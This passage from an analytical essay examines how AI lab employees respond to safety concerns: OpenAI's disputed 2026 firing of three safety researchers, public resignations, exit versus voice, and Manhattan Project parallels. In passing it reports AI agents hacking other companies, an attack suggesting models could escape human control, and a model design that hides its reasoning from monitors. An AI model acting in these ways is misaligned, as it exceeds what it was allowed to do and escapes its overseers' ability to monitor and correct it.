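By then OpenAI was also dealing with a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information had claimed that the company's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the article "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt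 as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had "parted ways with three individuals" who had mishandled sensitive information. It did not name them, but the Journal soon did.

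On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. In the letter, which Financial Express quotes at length, they denied being the source of The Information's article or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Balesni had checked with his managers throughout, and that Korbak had believed he was following company policy, some of which OpenAI was still writing during the investigation into the attack. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to make sure people could still monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field.

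OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. They said the company's investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, should commit to keeping models monitorable, and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks. They would not discuss the evidence, because they generally kept employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. When TechCrunch asked which policies, the company did not answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

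### What the two sides still dispute

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They repeatedly mishandled sensitive information, and not only in their work with outside evaluators | They put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, and the stated reason is a pretext |
| Did they leak company secrets? | It suspected them of leaking model designs, but has not published evidence that they did | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside |
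| Were they allowed to talk to outside researchers? | Yes, but it had not approved the use of Signal | Yes, and for Korbak it was part of the job |
| What did Wang do wrong? | It has not specified, but it had no problem with her access to an executive's inbox | OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening that inbox |
| Did they receive an explanation? | It keeps such matters private | Only a spoken one, without details |

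Maxwell Zeff, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal reported on the disappearing messages later in October. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* credited the story only to "a famous publication" and claimed that it did not reveal whom the researchers had been messaging, but the Journal's article names Greenblatt. The Journal also gives a more complicated account of the dismissals than The Hans India's headline suggests. Some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. Balesni and Korbak say managers gave this as a reason for dismissing them, while an OpenAI spokeswoman said the use of Signal was not the only reason.

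Deleted messages are poor evidence for either side. They might have contained a leak, and the researchers can no longer show that they didn't. But Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If most of his colleagues used them too, an honest investigator should not have been very suspicious of him for it. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material, and METR has since hired him.

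Wang's case is different because it concerns an inbox that she says OpenAI gave her access to for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI to remove the access almost a year before her dismissal, and it did not. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. If OpenAI had no problem with the access, it may object to something she did with the email, but it has not said what. The three dismissals may have had different causes, even though they happened on the same afternoon.

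The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation here than in the invented example. The three had criticised OpenAI for weeks while keeping their jobs, and the search for the source of a leak explains the timing just as well as retaliation does. OpenAI also had other reasons to worry about its secrets. A few weeks before the dismissals, a Saudi national was under arrest on suspicion of bugging the company's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

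Alexander offers a third explanation in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that the accusations "now seem to be false", and thinks OpenAI was most likely angry about the leak and fired some people near it to make a point. He cites no evidence for this, and he uses the case to argue that staff should organise. But Balesni has considered a similar explanation, writing that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

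An overzealous search for a leaker fits the known facts somewhat better than a plan to punish critics, because it explains the phone checks and why investigators also questioned other employees. But it does not explain Wang's dismissal well. OpenAI could also be right that all three seriously broke its rules, since outsiders have not seen what its investigators found. A lawsuit might force the company to produce this evidence, but news coverage up to the end of October mentions no lawsuit. The researchers have until about early April 2027 to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board.

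Neither side claims that OpenAI dismissed them for urging colleagues to stop work, so the case does not show how the company would treat someone who did. It does show that OpenAI will dismiss well-known safety researchers while journalists and Congress are watching it closely. Alexander expects bad publicity to discourage labs from firing strikers. It did not protect these three, although firing dozens of researchers at once would hurt a lab far more.

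### How legislators, the press and colleagues reacted

On the day of the first report, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, a political group that campaigns against billionaires' control of AI, accused the company of punishing the people it had hired to keep the public safe. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported both comments, and also that Casar had introduced a bill in September to pause the development of advanced AI.

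On that first day the public had only the Journal's report and a short statement from OpenAI. Someone who already distrusted the company could reasonably have suspected retaliation, as in the bottom row of the table of invented probabilities, but Casar had hardly any new evidence. His word "whistleblowers" also doesn't quite match the researchers' account, because a whistleblower usually tells outsiders what a company is hiding, and the researchers insist that they disclosed no secrets.

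By the end of the month, twenty members of the House of Representatives had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The letter linked the dismissals to a demand about AI development, as a campaigner would want. But all twenty were Democrats, the minority party, and they made up less than 5 per cent of the House.

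News organisations mostly reported both sides. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* said the firings "raised awkward questions" so soon after OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies. Associated Press (2026) called them the latest sign of turmoil at AI companies over safety. Reporters could fit the dismissals into a larger story about the summer's hacks and resignations. In a quieter year, the firing of three researchers might have received much less coverage.

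OpenAI's remaining staff know more than outsiders do about how the company usually enforces its rules. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Both accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, but employees who are afraid have good reason not to confirm them under their own names.

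Staff may also become more cautious even if they believe OpenAI's account. If Korbak did break a rule while doing his job, his colleagues need to know which one, and they would be sensible to avoid auditors until they find out. Someone considering a job at OpenAI has the same problem, especially if she would work with outside evaluators. Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would help the company too, because if it later accused someone of breaking them, employees would find it harder to dismiss the accusation as a pretext.

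### The dismissals of 2024

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Izmailov had also worked on that team before moving to reasoning research. The reports did not make clear what they had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

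Some outsiders suspected a political motive. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* suggests the firing might show that Altman still bore a grudge. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* adds that Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. But Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo apparently didn't sign it either, and both later resigned rather than being fired. OpenAI had also been advertising for an "insider risk" investigator since at least January, which makes it more believable that the firing came from an ordinary leak inquiry.

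Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz welcomed the details of his account but added the caution "at least according to Leopold". If a company keeps employment matters private, outsiders often have to judge a dismissal with the dismissed person as their only detailed source.

In both the 2024 and 2026 cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information, the researchers said their contact with outsiders was innocent, and the public never saw the evidence. A sceptic might conclude that OpenAI uses leaks as an excuse to remove safety staff. But safety researchers may talk to outsiders more than most employees do, since many people in their field work at universities and nonprofits, so a company that enforced its confidentiality rules fairly might still dismiss them at a higher rate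 than other staff.

OpenAI has also given a different kind of reason for dismissing a critic. In February 2026 KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had fired a top safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Who is right may differ across the three employees' disputes, so outsiders should be careful about treating them as a pattern.

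Congress paid more attention to OpenAI's contracts in the summer of 2024. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's severance and confidentiality agreements could penalise staff for reporting concerns to the authorities. Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, then demanded documents from Altman, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). A few days earlier, four Democratic senators and an independent had written to Altman about his safety promises. OpenAI had already cancelled the clauses that barred former employees from criticising it.

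Outsiders could check complaints about these agreements more easily than complaints about a dismissal, where they would have to judge a manager's motive. A senator could read the contract and see what it forbade. The agreements also applied to many employees, so the company could not answer by accusing one of them of misconduct. These differences may have made it easier for a Republican to take up the issue.

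### Whether being dismissed helps the cause

Some people who want AI development to stop may think they have little to lose by provoking their employer. If the lab gives in, they have won, and if it fires them, the news will carry their warning to the public. The second half of this argument depends on five claims:

1. The dismissal brings the warning to people who would not otherwise have heard it.
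2. They learn about the danger, and not only about a quarrel over someone's job.
3. They take the warning more seriously because the person who gave it lost her job.
4. Enough of them then press the lab or the government to change something.
5. The change is worth more than what the cause loses through the dismissal.

The events of October support the first claim. The Straits Times reprinted Balesni's post about human extinction three weeks after he wrote it, because OpenAI had just fired him. The letter also received far more attention than an internal memo with the same three requests would have. In 2024, by contrast, the first reports of the dismissals contained no warning from either researcher, because nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. If a critic has not already stated her views in public, her dismissal may publicise only the employer's accusation.

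Readers in 2026 learned something about the danger, because the Journal explained why researchers want to read a model's chain of thought and how new designs might prevent that. But it also had to explain the phone searches, the deleted messages and the inbox, and a reader with little time is more likely to remember those.

People may take a warning more seriously if the speaker was dismissed for giving it, since few would risk a very well-paid job for something they didn't believe. The dismissal is evidence that the speaker was sincere, but many sincere people have been wrong about technology. The evidence is weaker if the employee didn't expect to lose the job. Korbak had publicly praised OpenAI for letting him criticize the company, so he may not have thought he was risking much.

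The fourth claim has the least support. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, but Altman had already promised on 12 September to bring in outside evaluators. Casar's bill to pause AI also came before the dismissals. In the clearest political response, House Democrats wrote to ask OpenAI to continue a pause that had already begun. None of this shows that the dismissals changed what the company did. The dismissals may have made it harder for OpenAI to quietly drop its promise about evaluators, because the researchers had warned that the company might use their firing as an excuse to do so.

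Attention also tends to fade unless something new happens. The October story returned to the news when the researchers published their letter, when OpenAI replied, when the Journal reported the phone checks and when the members of Congress wrote to Altman. A dismissed employee can make some news herself, but she soon runs out of things to reveal, and what she knows about the lab's models becomes less useful with each release.

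#### The effect on colleagues

The fifth claim holds only if the gains outweigh the damage inside the lab. OpenAI lost the person who had dealt with METR on its behalf and one of the main writers of its staff's proposal to keep models monitorable. Wang fears that employees will now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If she is right, the dismissals have made outside audits less useful just as OpenAI was promising more of them, because auditors who can read a company's records may still need staff to tell them where to look.

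Losing a few outspoken people can also make a later stoppage less likely. Granovetter's threshold model implies that a protest may never start if the people willing to go first have left. Those who remain may also wait for more colleagues to join than they would have before. But anger could have the opposite effect. Wang urged employees to "take a stand" against such dismissals, and some undecided employees might join a protest over the treatment of three colleagues they knew and trusted.

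Even a large fall in staff numbers is hard to interpret. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had shrunk from about 30 to 16. He thought most of those who left had been "individually giving up". According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. But he linked this effect to the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff, not to the dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov.

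#### Broken rules and courted dismissals

A critic who really has broken a serious rule gives people a reason to ignore her warning. Readers who cannot judge whether AI models hide their reasoning may judge her instead, even though how she stored her messages has nothing to do with that question. The accusation also makes it awkward for allies to defend her, because if they call her honest and the company later publishes proof of a leak, they lose credibility too.

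A dismissal does more damage to an employee's cause if she seems to have wanted it. Suppose an engineer emails a model's confidential design to a journalist and waits for the company to react. Almost any employer would dismiss her, whether or not it tolerates criticism, so outsiders learn nothing about how the company treats critics. They may also suspect that she wanted fame, and the company can present itself as protecting a dangerous technology from a reckless employee. If the leak helped rival labs build the same model, it would also have worsened the problem she was worried about.

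An employee can accept the risk of dismissal without seeking it. She might openly refuse to work on a model, keep the lab's secrets and offer to return if the lab brings in independent evaluators. The lab may still dismiss her, but it would then have to defend dismissing her for the refusal, or find another reason and persuade people that it was the real one.

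## Whether staying gives more leverage than leaving

An employee who objects to her lab's work can usually resign before anyone dismisses her. She would then stop contributing to the work and be freer to criticise it. If she stays, she keeps her access to information and can join any colleagues who later stop work. People who agree about the danger of AI still disagree about which choice puts more pressure on a lab.

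### Exit and voice

People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or try to change it from within. The usual names for these choices, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

Employees' objections can carry more weight when they might leave, because managers have a reason to listen to them. But once they leave, they can no longer object from inside. Hirschman had seen this problem in Nigeria, where the state railway kept giving poor service even though many customers were switching to lorries. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had left first. The government covered the railway's losses, so the railway could survive without their money, and it no longer had to deal with its most determined critics. A lab could similarly lose its critics if its most worried researchers resigned.

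Hirschman also pointed out that people can't always escape an organisation's effects by leaving it. A researcher who fears human extinction will be in just as much danger in her next job. This is a good reason to stay and try to improve the lab, but Hirschman warned that it can also trap people. The more harm they think an organisation could do, the more strongly they feel they must stay to prevent the worst. One of his examples was the officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, whose objections were predictable and easy to discount.

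### What leaving can achieve

The simplest reason to leave is that the work speeds up the AI race. In 2023 a LessWrong user posted a plea for employees of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other AI companies to quit at once for this reason. One reader, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 50 per cent, still thought the employees should stay, because their replacements would probably be almost as good at the work and care far less about the risk.

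How easily a lab can replace an employee affects both how much she would slow the AI race by leaving and how much leverage she has if she stays. If the lab can fill her post within a month, both are small. If nobody else can do her job, a threat to stop would worry her managers, but her work also speeds up the race considerably. She therefore can't easily claim both that someone else would do the work anyway and that she is saving her leverage for a strike. Those claims are consistent only if her whole team would be much harder to replace than she is.

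Leaving can also make a warning more believable. Some people suspect the labs of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, but they have less reason to suspect someone who gives up a fortune to describe it. An employee who waits until most of her shares have vested loses much less, though, and one who moves to a rival lab may lose nothing. A resignation also becomes less striking if many people have already resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes dramatic departures as "not uncommon" in the industry.

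People who have left can usually speak more freely. A lab employee who gives interviews wrote on LessWrong that listeners should assume anyone representing a large company isn't saying everything they think. But a contract may forbid former employees from criticising the company, and what they know about its models soon goes out of date.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is the best evidence that one person can win something by leaving. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism and let him keep the shares. He won more freedom to speak for people who leave, but the company did not have to change how it built its models.

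Another reason to leave, according to Bengio, is that people who stay may lose the ability to judge their own work. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this. He doesn't condemn people who stay, but asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to take part.

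People who leave can deceive themselves too, since they have a reason to believe their sacrifice was worthwhile. And someone may stay because she has weighed the arguments and reached a different conclusion. One reader of the 2023 post was irritated at being told he secretly agreed with its author, and compared this to a Christian telling an unbeliever that he already knows Jesus is God.

Bengio also has a stake in whether researchers leave. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells the labs' researchers that LawZero needs "people like you". In October, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero gives some researchers a realistic alternative to a lab, although it could hire only a small fraction of those at the labs.

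### What staying can achieve

Bengio concedes that lab employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Employees may hear of a dangerous plan while managers can still change it. But they don't see everything. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, criticised Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal law on AI. The draft would let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks the secrecy made it very hard for anyone inside or outside the company to object.

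Someone who stays can object repeatedly. Wiblin wants staff to do so "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thinks such pressure has worked well given how little effort people have put into it, partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys". After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft that limited US states' powers. Wiblin urged its employees to keep pressing, because the promised changes would still not let a state halt a model's training. It isn't clear how much Anthropic's staff contributed to the first concession, but those who stayed could try to influence the next draft.

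Objecting from inside can also take a lot of work and change nothing. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes trying to keep Google from making an unethical deal with the military. The researcher wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee the military's use of AI, and experts in military and surveillance law praised it. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but it got no further before Google signed its deal. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. Such assurances make it hard to organise a protest, because colleagues see no need to stop something managers say won't happen.

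For a stoppage, the most important reason to stay is that only employees can strike. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander advises people who stay to organise, and Pamela Mishkin of the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff also wants them to use their leverage rather than just stay. Mishkin had already left OpenAI, so people who leave can still help employees organise.

But employees may save their leverage for later and then never use it. One reader of the 2023 post thought that a strike would get people fired then but might accomplish something in a year or two. More than three years later, no researchers at a frontier lab have gone on strike over AI risk. There is nearly always a reason to wait, such as a hesitant colleague or shares that vest in spring. Meanwhile, AI agents may be taking over the work that gives employees their leverage.

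The value of staying for a later stoppage depends on several things going right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher could do 1 unit of good by resigning publicly today, or 20 units by taking part in a successful stoppage later. There is a 20 per cent chance that her colleagues organise one, a 50 per cent chance that she joins if they do, and a 30 per cent chance that it succeeds if she joins. Waiting is worth 0.6 units (20 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3), so she would do more good by leaving. If she were 90 per cent certain to join, waiting would be worth 1.08 units, slightly more than leaving. The example ignores any harm her work might do in the meantime and any good she could do by objecting.

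Staying is also easier to reverse than leaving, because an employee who stays can resign later, but one who resigns may never be rehired. This is a good reason to wait for a particular event, such as a decision about a training run, but not to wait indefinitely, because it will be just as true next month.

Some people stay mainly because they think they make the lab more careful. A commenter on LessWrong argued that when one worried employee quits, the only change is that the lab becomes less aware of the risks. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that work presented as safety research can speed up the race. Their example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers, which also helped companies turn their models into popular products.

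### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Most of the well-known researchers who had left labs with a public warning worked on safety, but Coxon had helped make models more capable, as TIME pointed out in an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

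He told TIME that he left because he had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single discovery. OpenAI had just claimed to have solved a famous problem in mathematics with about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, and he feared that similar progress in AI research would accelerate further progress. The Hugging Face attack made it seem plausible to him that models could escape human control.

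In his post on X, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he was milder about Anthropic in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what it might do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

Before leaving, Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He decided against the move because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He also talked to Kokotajlo, who told him that leaving was the right decision.

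Anthropic employees had to stay six months before any shares vested, and Coxon left after four. He therefore gave up all his Anthropic equity and could say he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI shares, so his criticism of that company could also have cost him money.

#### The audience and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon's post had almost 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Fortune (2026) put the total at over 150 million two days later. X counts a view when the post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read it may be far lower, and the figure doesn't measure how many agreed.

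In the passage quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he asked whether other researchers should put their heads down because the race was happening anyway, or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not ask them to resign.

Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic really believed AI could kill everyone. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Nolan saw this support from current staff as the main difference from earlier resignations. Their support made Coxon hard to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee, and his resignation gave them an occasion to speak.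 Within two days, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, both safety researchers, announced that they were resigning too.

#### What followed and what he caused

Many things happened in the weeks after Coxon's post, but some of them had begun earlier.

| What followed | What was already under way | Coxon's likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei called for slower progress | OpenAI's chief scientist had said the day before Coxon's post that he expected labs to slow down; OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training | He probably made the executives speak sooner or more plainly |
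| Benton and Engels resigned | The Hugging Face attack had worried staff at several labs since July | He may have affected when they left |
| Dozens of members of Congress called for action | Ted Lieu was promoting a "kill switch" bill, and Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI | He brought the subject far more attention, but Congress did not quickly pass a law |
| Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October | States and cities were already preparing their own rules | The council's speaker invited him, but he was not the source of all the bills |

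The Hugging Face attack, rather than Coxon's resignation, could explain much of this. It alarmed Coxon, but also his colleagues, the executives and Congress, who might have acted at about the same time even if he had stayed. The public was also ready to listen. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described a growing backlash over data centres, electricity bills and jobs, shortly before the midterm elections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that similar warnings from others had not drawn the same response.

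Coxon got the attention of politicians. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing his bill, which suggests that it mostly gave him another argument for something he already wanted. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the post persuaded them.

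*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) gives a less favorable account of the response. Members of Congress had many proposals, but the Republican leaders of both chambers did not treat the matter as urgent, and the House had only four more working days before the election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

Coxon also couldn't control what others did with the attention. On 13 September he said on television that Congress should let the labs regulate themselves while it worked out a longer-term framework, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. Julie Menin, the New York council speaker who invited him to testify, rejected self-regulation on the day of the hearing. Among other measures, she wanted to pay whistleblowers a share of AI companies' fines, The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York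 City Council AI hearing* reported. Coxon asked the council for a slowdown in frontier development and warned that a kill switch would not be enough in the long run.

He probably made the public debate much larger and the executives' statements somewhat stronger, and he made it easier for staff to speak. It is much harder to show that he slowed any lab's work. Eleven days before he resigned, OpenAI had begun to train a model considerably more powerful than its latest release. In late September it decided to hold back a new model after that model did poorly in safety evaluations.

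### What Shaya Zarkesh saw from outside

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic shortly before Coxon but did not publish an explanation until 26 November, a week after the company listed its shares. Zarkesh had joined in October 2024, researched how to train models to use computers, and rose to lead a team that built tools for the company's researchers. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that one reason for leaving was no longer being confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

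In the letter, Zarkesh says he believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but thinks these good intentions have led the company astray. If its staff believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify compromises on safety. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to think that pushing it forward was desirable.

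Zarkesh's experience supports Bengio's claim that staying affects people's judgement. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, including employees of other labs, and was surprised by how much they strengthened doubts that had begun inside the company. But many of those people worked in AI safety or reported on the industry, so they may have been unusually critical of the labs. Zarkesh moved from one group with a strong shared view to another, and we can't tell from the change which group was right.

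Many of the colleagues Zarkesh is addressing would probably reply that Anthropic can influence the industry only if it has one of the best models. Its safety rules may become standards, but nobody would copy a company that had fallen far behind. This argument is reasonable, but staff could use it to defend almost any compromise that kept Anthropic ahead, unless they had decided beforehand which compromises they would refuse.

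### Rotblat and Szilard

Two physicists who worked on the atomic bomb made opposite choices. Joseph Rotblat, who was born in Poland, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt. He no longer had his reason for being at Los Alamos, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

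The authorities let Joseph Rotblat leave the Manhattan Project on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why, so they had no chance to follow his example, and the project continued without him. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that many of the other scientists with doubts had stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some wanted to wait until after the test to discuss its use, and others feared for their careers.

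Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped persuade the US government to start nuclear research in 1939, stayed at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had knowingly refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, and it reached the office of the Secretary of War on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, but Truman almost certainly never saw it.

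Szilard's petition failed even though many of his colleagues shared his doubts. In an official poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory in July, only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. But the petition was dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. The army already had a working bomb and hardly needed the Chicago scientists, who had not threatened to stop work. They had much more leverage a year or two earlier, when many of them still thought they were racing Germany.

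Neither Szilard nor Rotblat changed how the bomb was used, but both were more effective after the war, when they could speak publicly. Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put civilians in charge instead. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

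Rotblat's departure is a poor guide to public resignations like Coxon's, because he had to keep his reasons secret. Szilard's petition is a closer parallel to objections inside the labs. Like its signers, researchers who wait to object until a dangerous model has passed its final tests may find that the company no longer needs them to finish it.

### Threats, joint departures and conditions for leaving

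An employee could threaten to quit unless she gets what she wants, instead of staying quietly or resigning at once. Alexander reports this advice from people who help concerned tech workers. If the employee makes the threat privately, her manager can concede without appearing to give in to pressure, and she keeps her job.

A private threat works best for someone the lab badly needs. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so his managers could probably have let him go easily, and he put more pressure on them by leaving publicly. A chief scientist might achieve more in a private conversation than by posting publicly. But if the company refuses and she stays, nobody will believe her next threat. The company may also offer her money or a new job instead of the change she asked for. If she acts alone and only on her own behalf, she also has little legal protection in the United States.

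Several people can increase the pressure by leaving together. A commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, calls the risk of losing staff "potentially fatal" for AI labs. Benton and Engels resigned within two days of Coxon, but the three decided separately, at two companies, and none had offered to stay in return for a particular change. If they had agreed on a demand and a deadline with their teams, their managers would have had a reason to make a specific change.

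People who leave together also need to agree on what they will do next. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together to put safety first, but their company ended up competing with OpenAI to build more capable models. A group that wants to slow that race could promise not to work on such models for a year or two, although its members might then need savings or another source of income.

Someone who decides to stay can write down in advance what would make her leave. She might resolve to resign if outside evaluators still have no access to the company's systems by 1 March, or if managers release a model that has failed the company's own safety tests. She should choose conditions she can observe. "If the company becomes reckless" is too vague, because by the time it happens she may have grown used to behaviour that would once have shocked her.

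A written condition for leaving protects an employee best against gradual change. Suppose an Anthropic employee took the job because the company did not intend to push the frontier forward, and wrote down that she would leave if this changed. According to Zarkesh's account of the company's history, it did change. Without the note, she might have accepted each small step because it differed so little from the one before.

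People can keep the exact terms of a promise and still disappoint those who relied on it. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, by a former researcher there, recalls that Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of killer robots. In 2026 he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but he stayed at Google after it made its own deal with the military. The former researcher thinks Dean failed to live up to the pledge. Dean could answer that the reported terms of the deal exclude autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A pledge that named the kind of contract he would refuse, and committed him to resign if Google signed one, would have left less room for disagreement.

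She could give a friend outside the company a copy of her condition for leaving and ask to be reminded of it. If she later wants to change the condition, the friend can help her judge whether she has learned something that makes it unreasonable or is only looking for an excuse to stay. If she shows it to colleagues with similar conditions, they may find that several of them would leave over the same decision, and they could tell their managers so together before the company makes it. If she shows it only to her manager, it becomes a private threat, and the company may do just enough to avoid triggering it. That could still be a good result if the condition matters.
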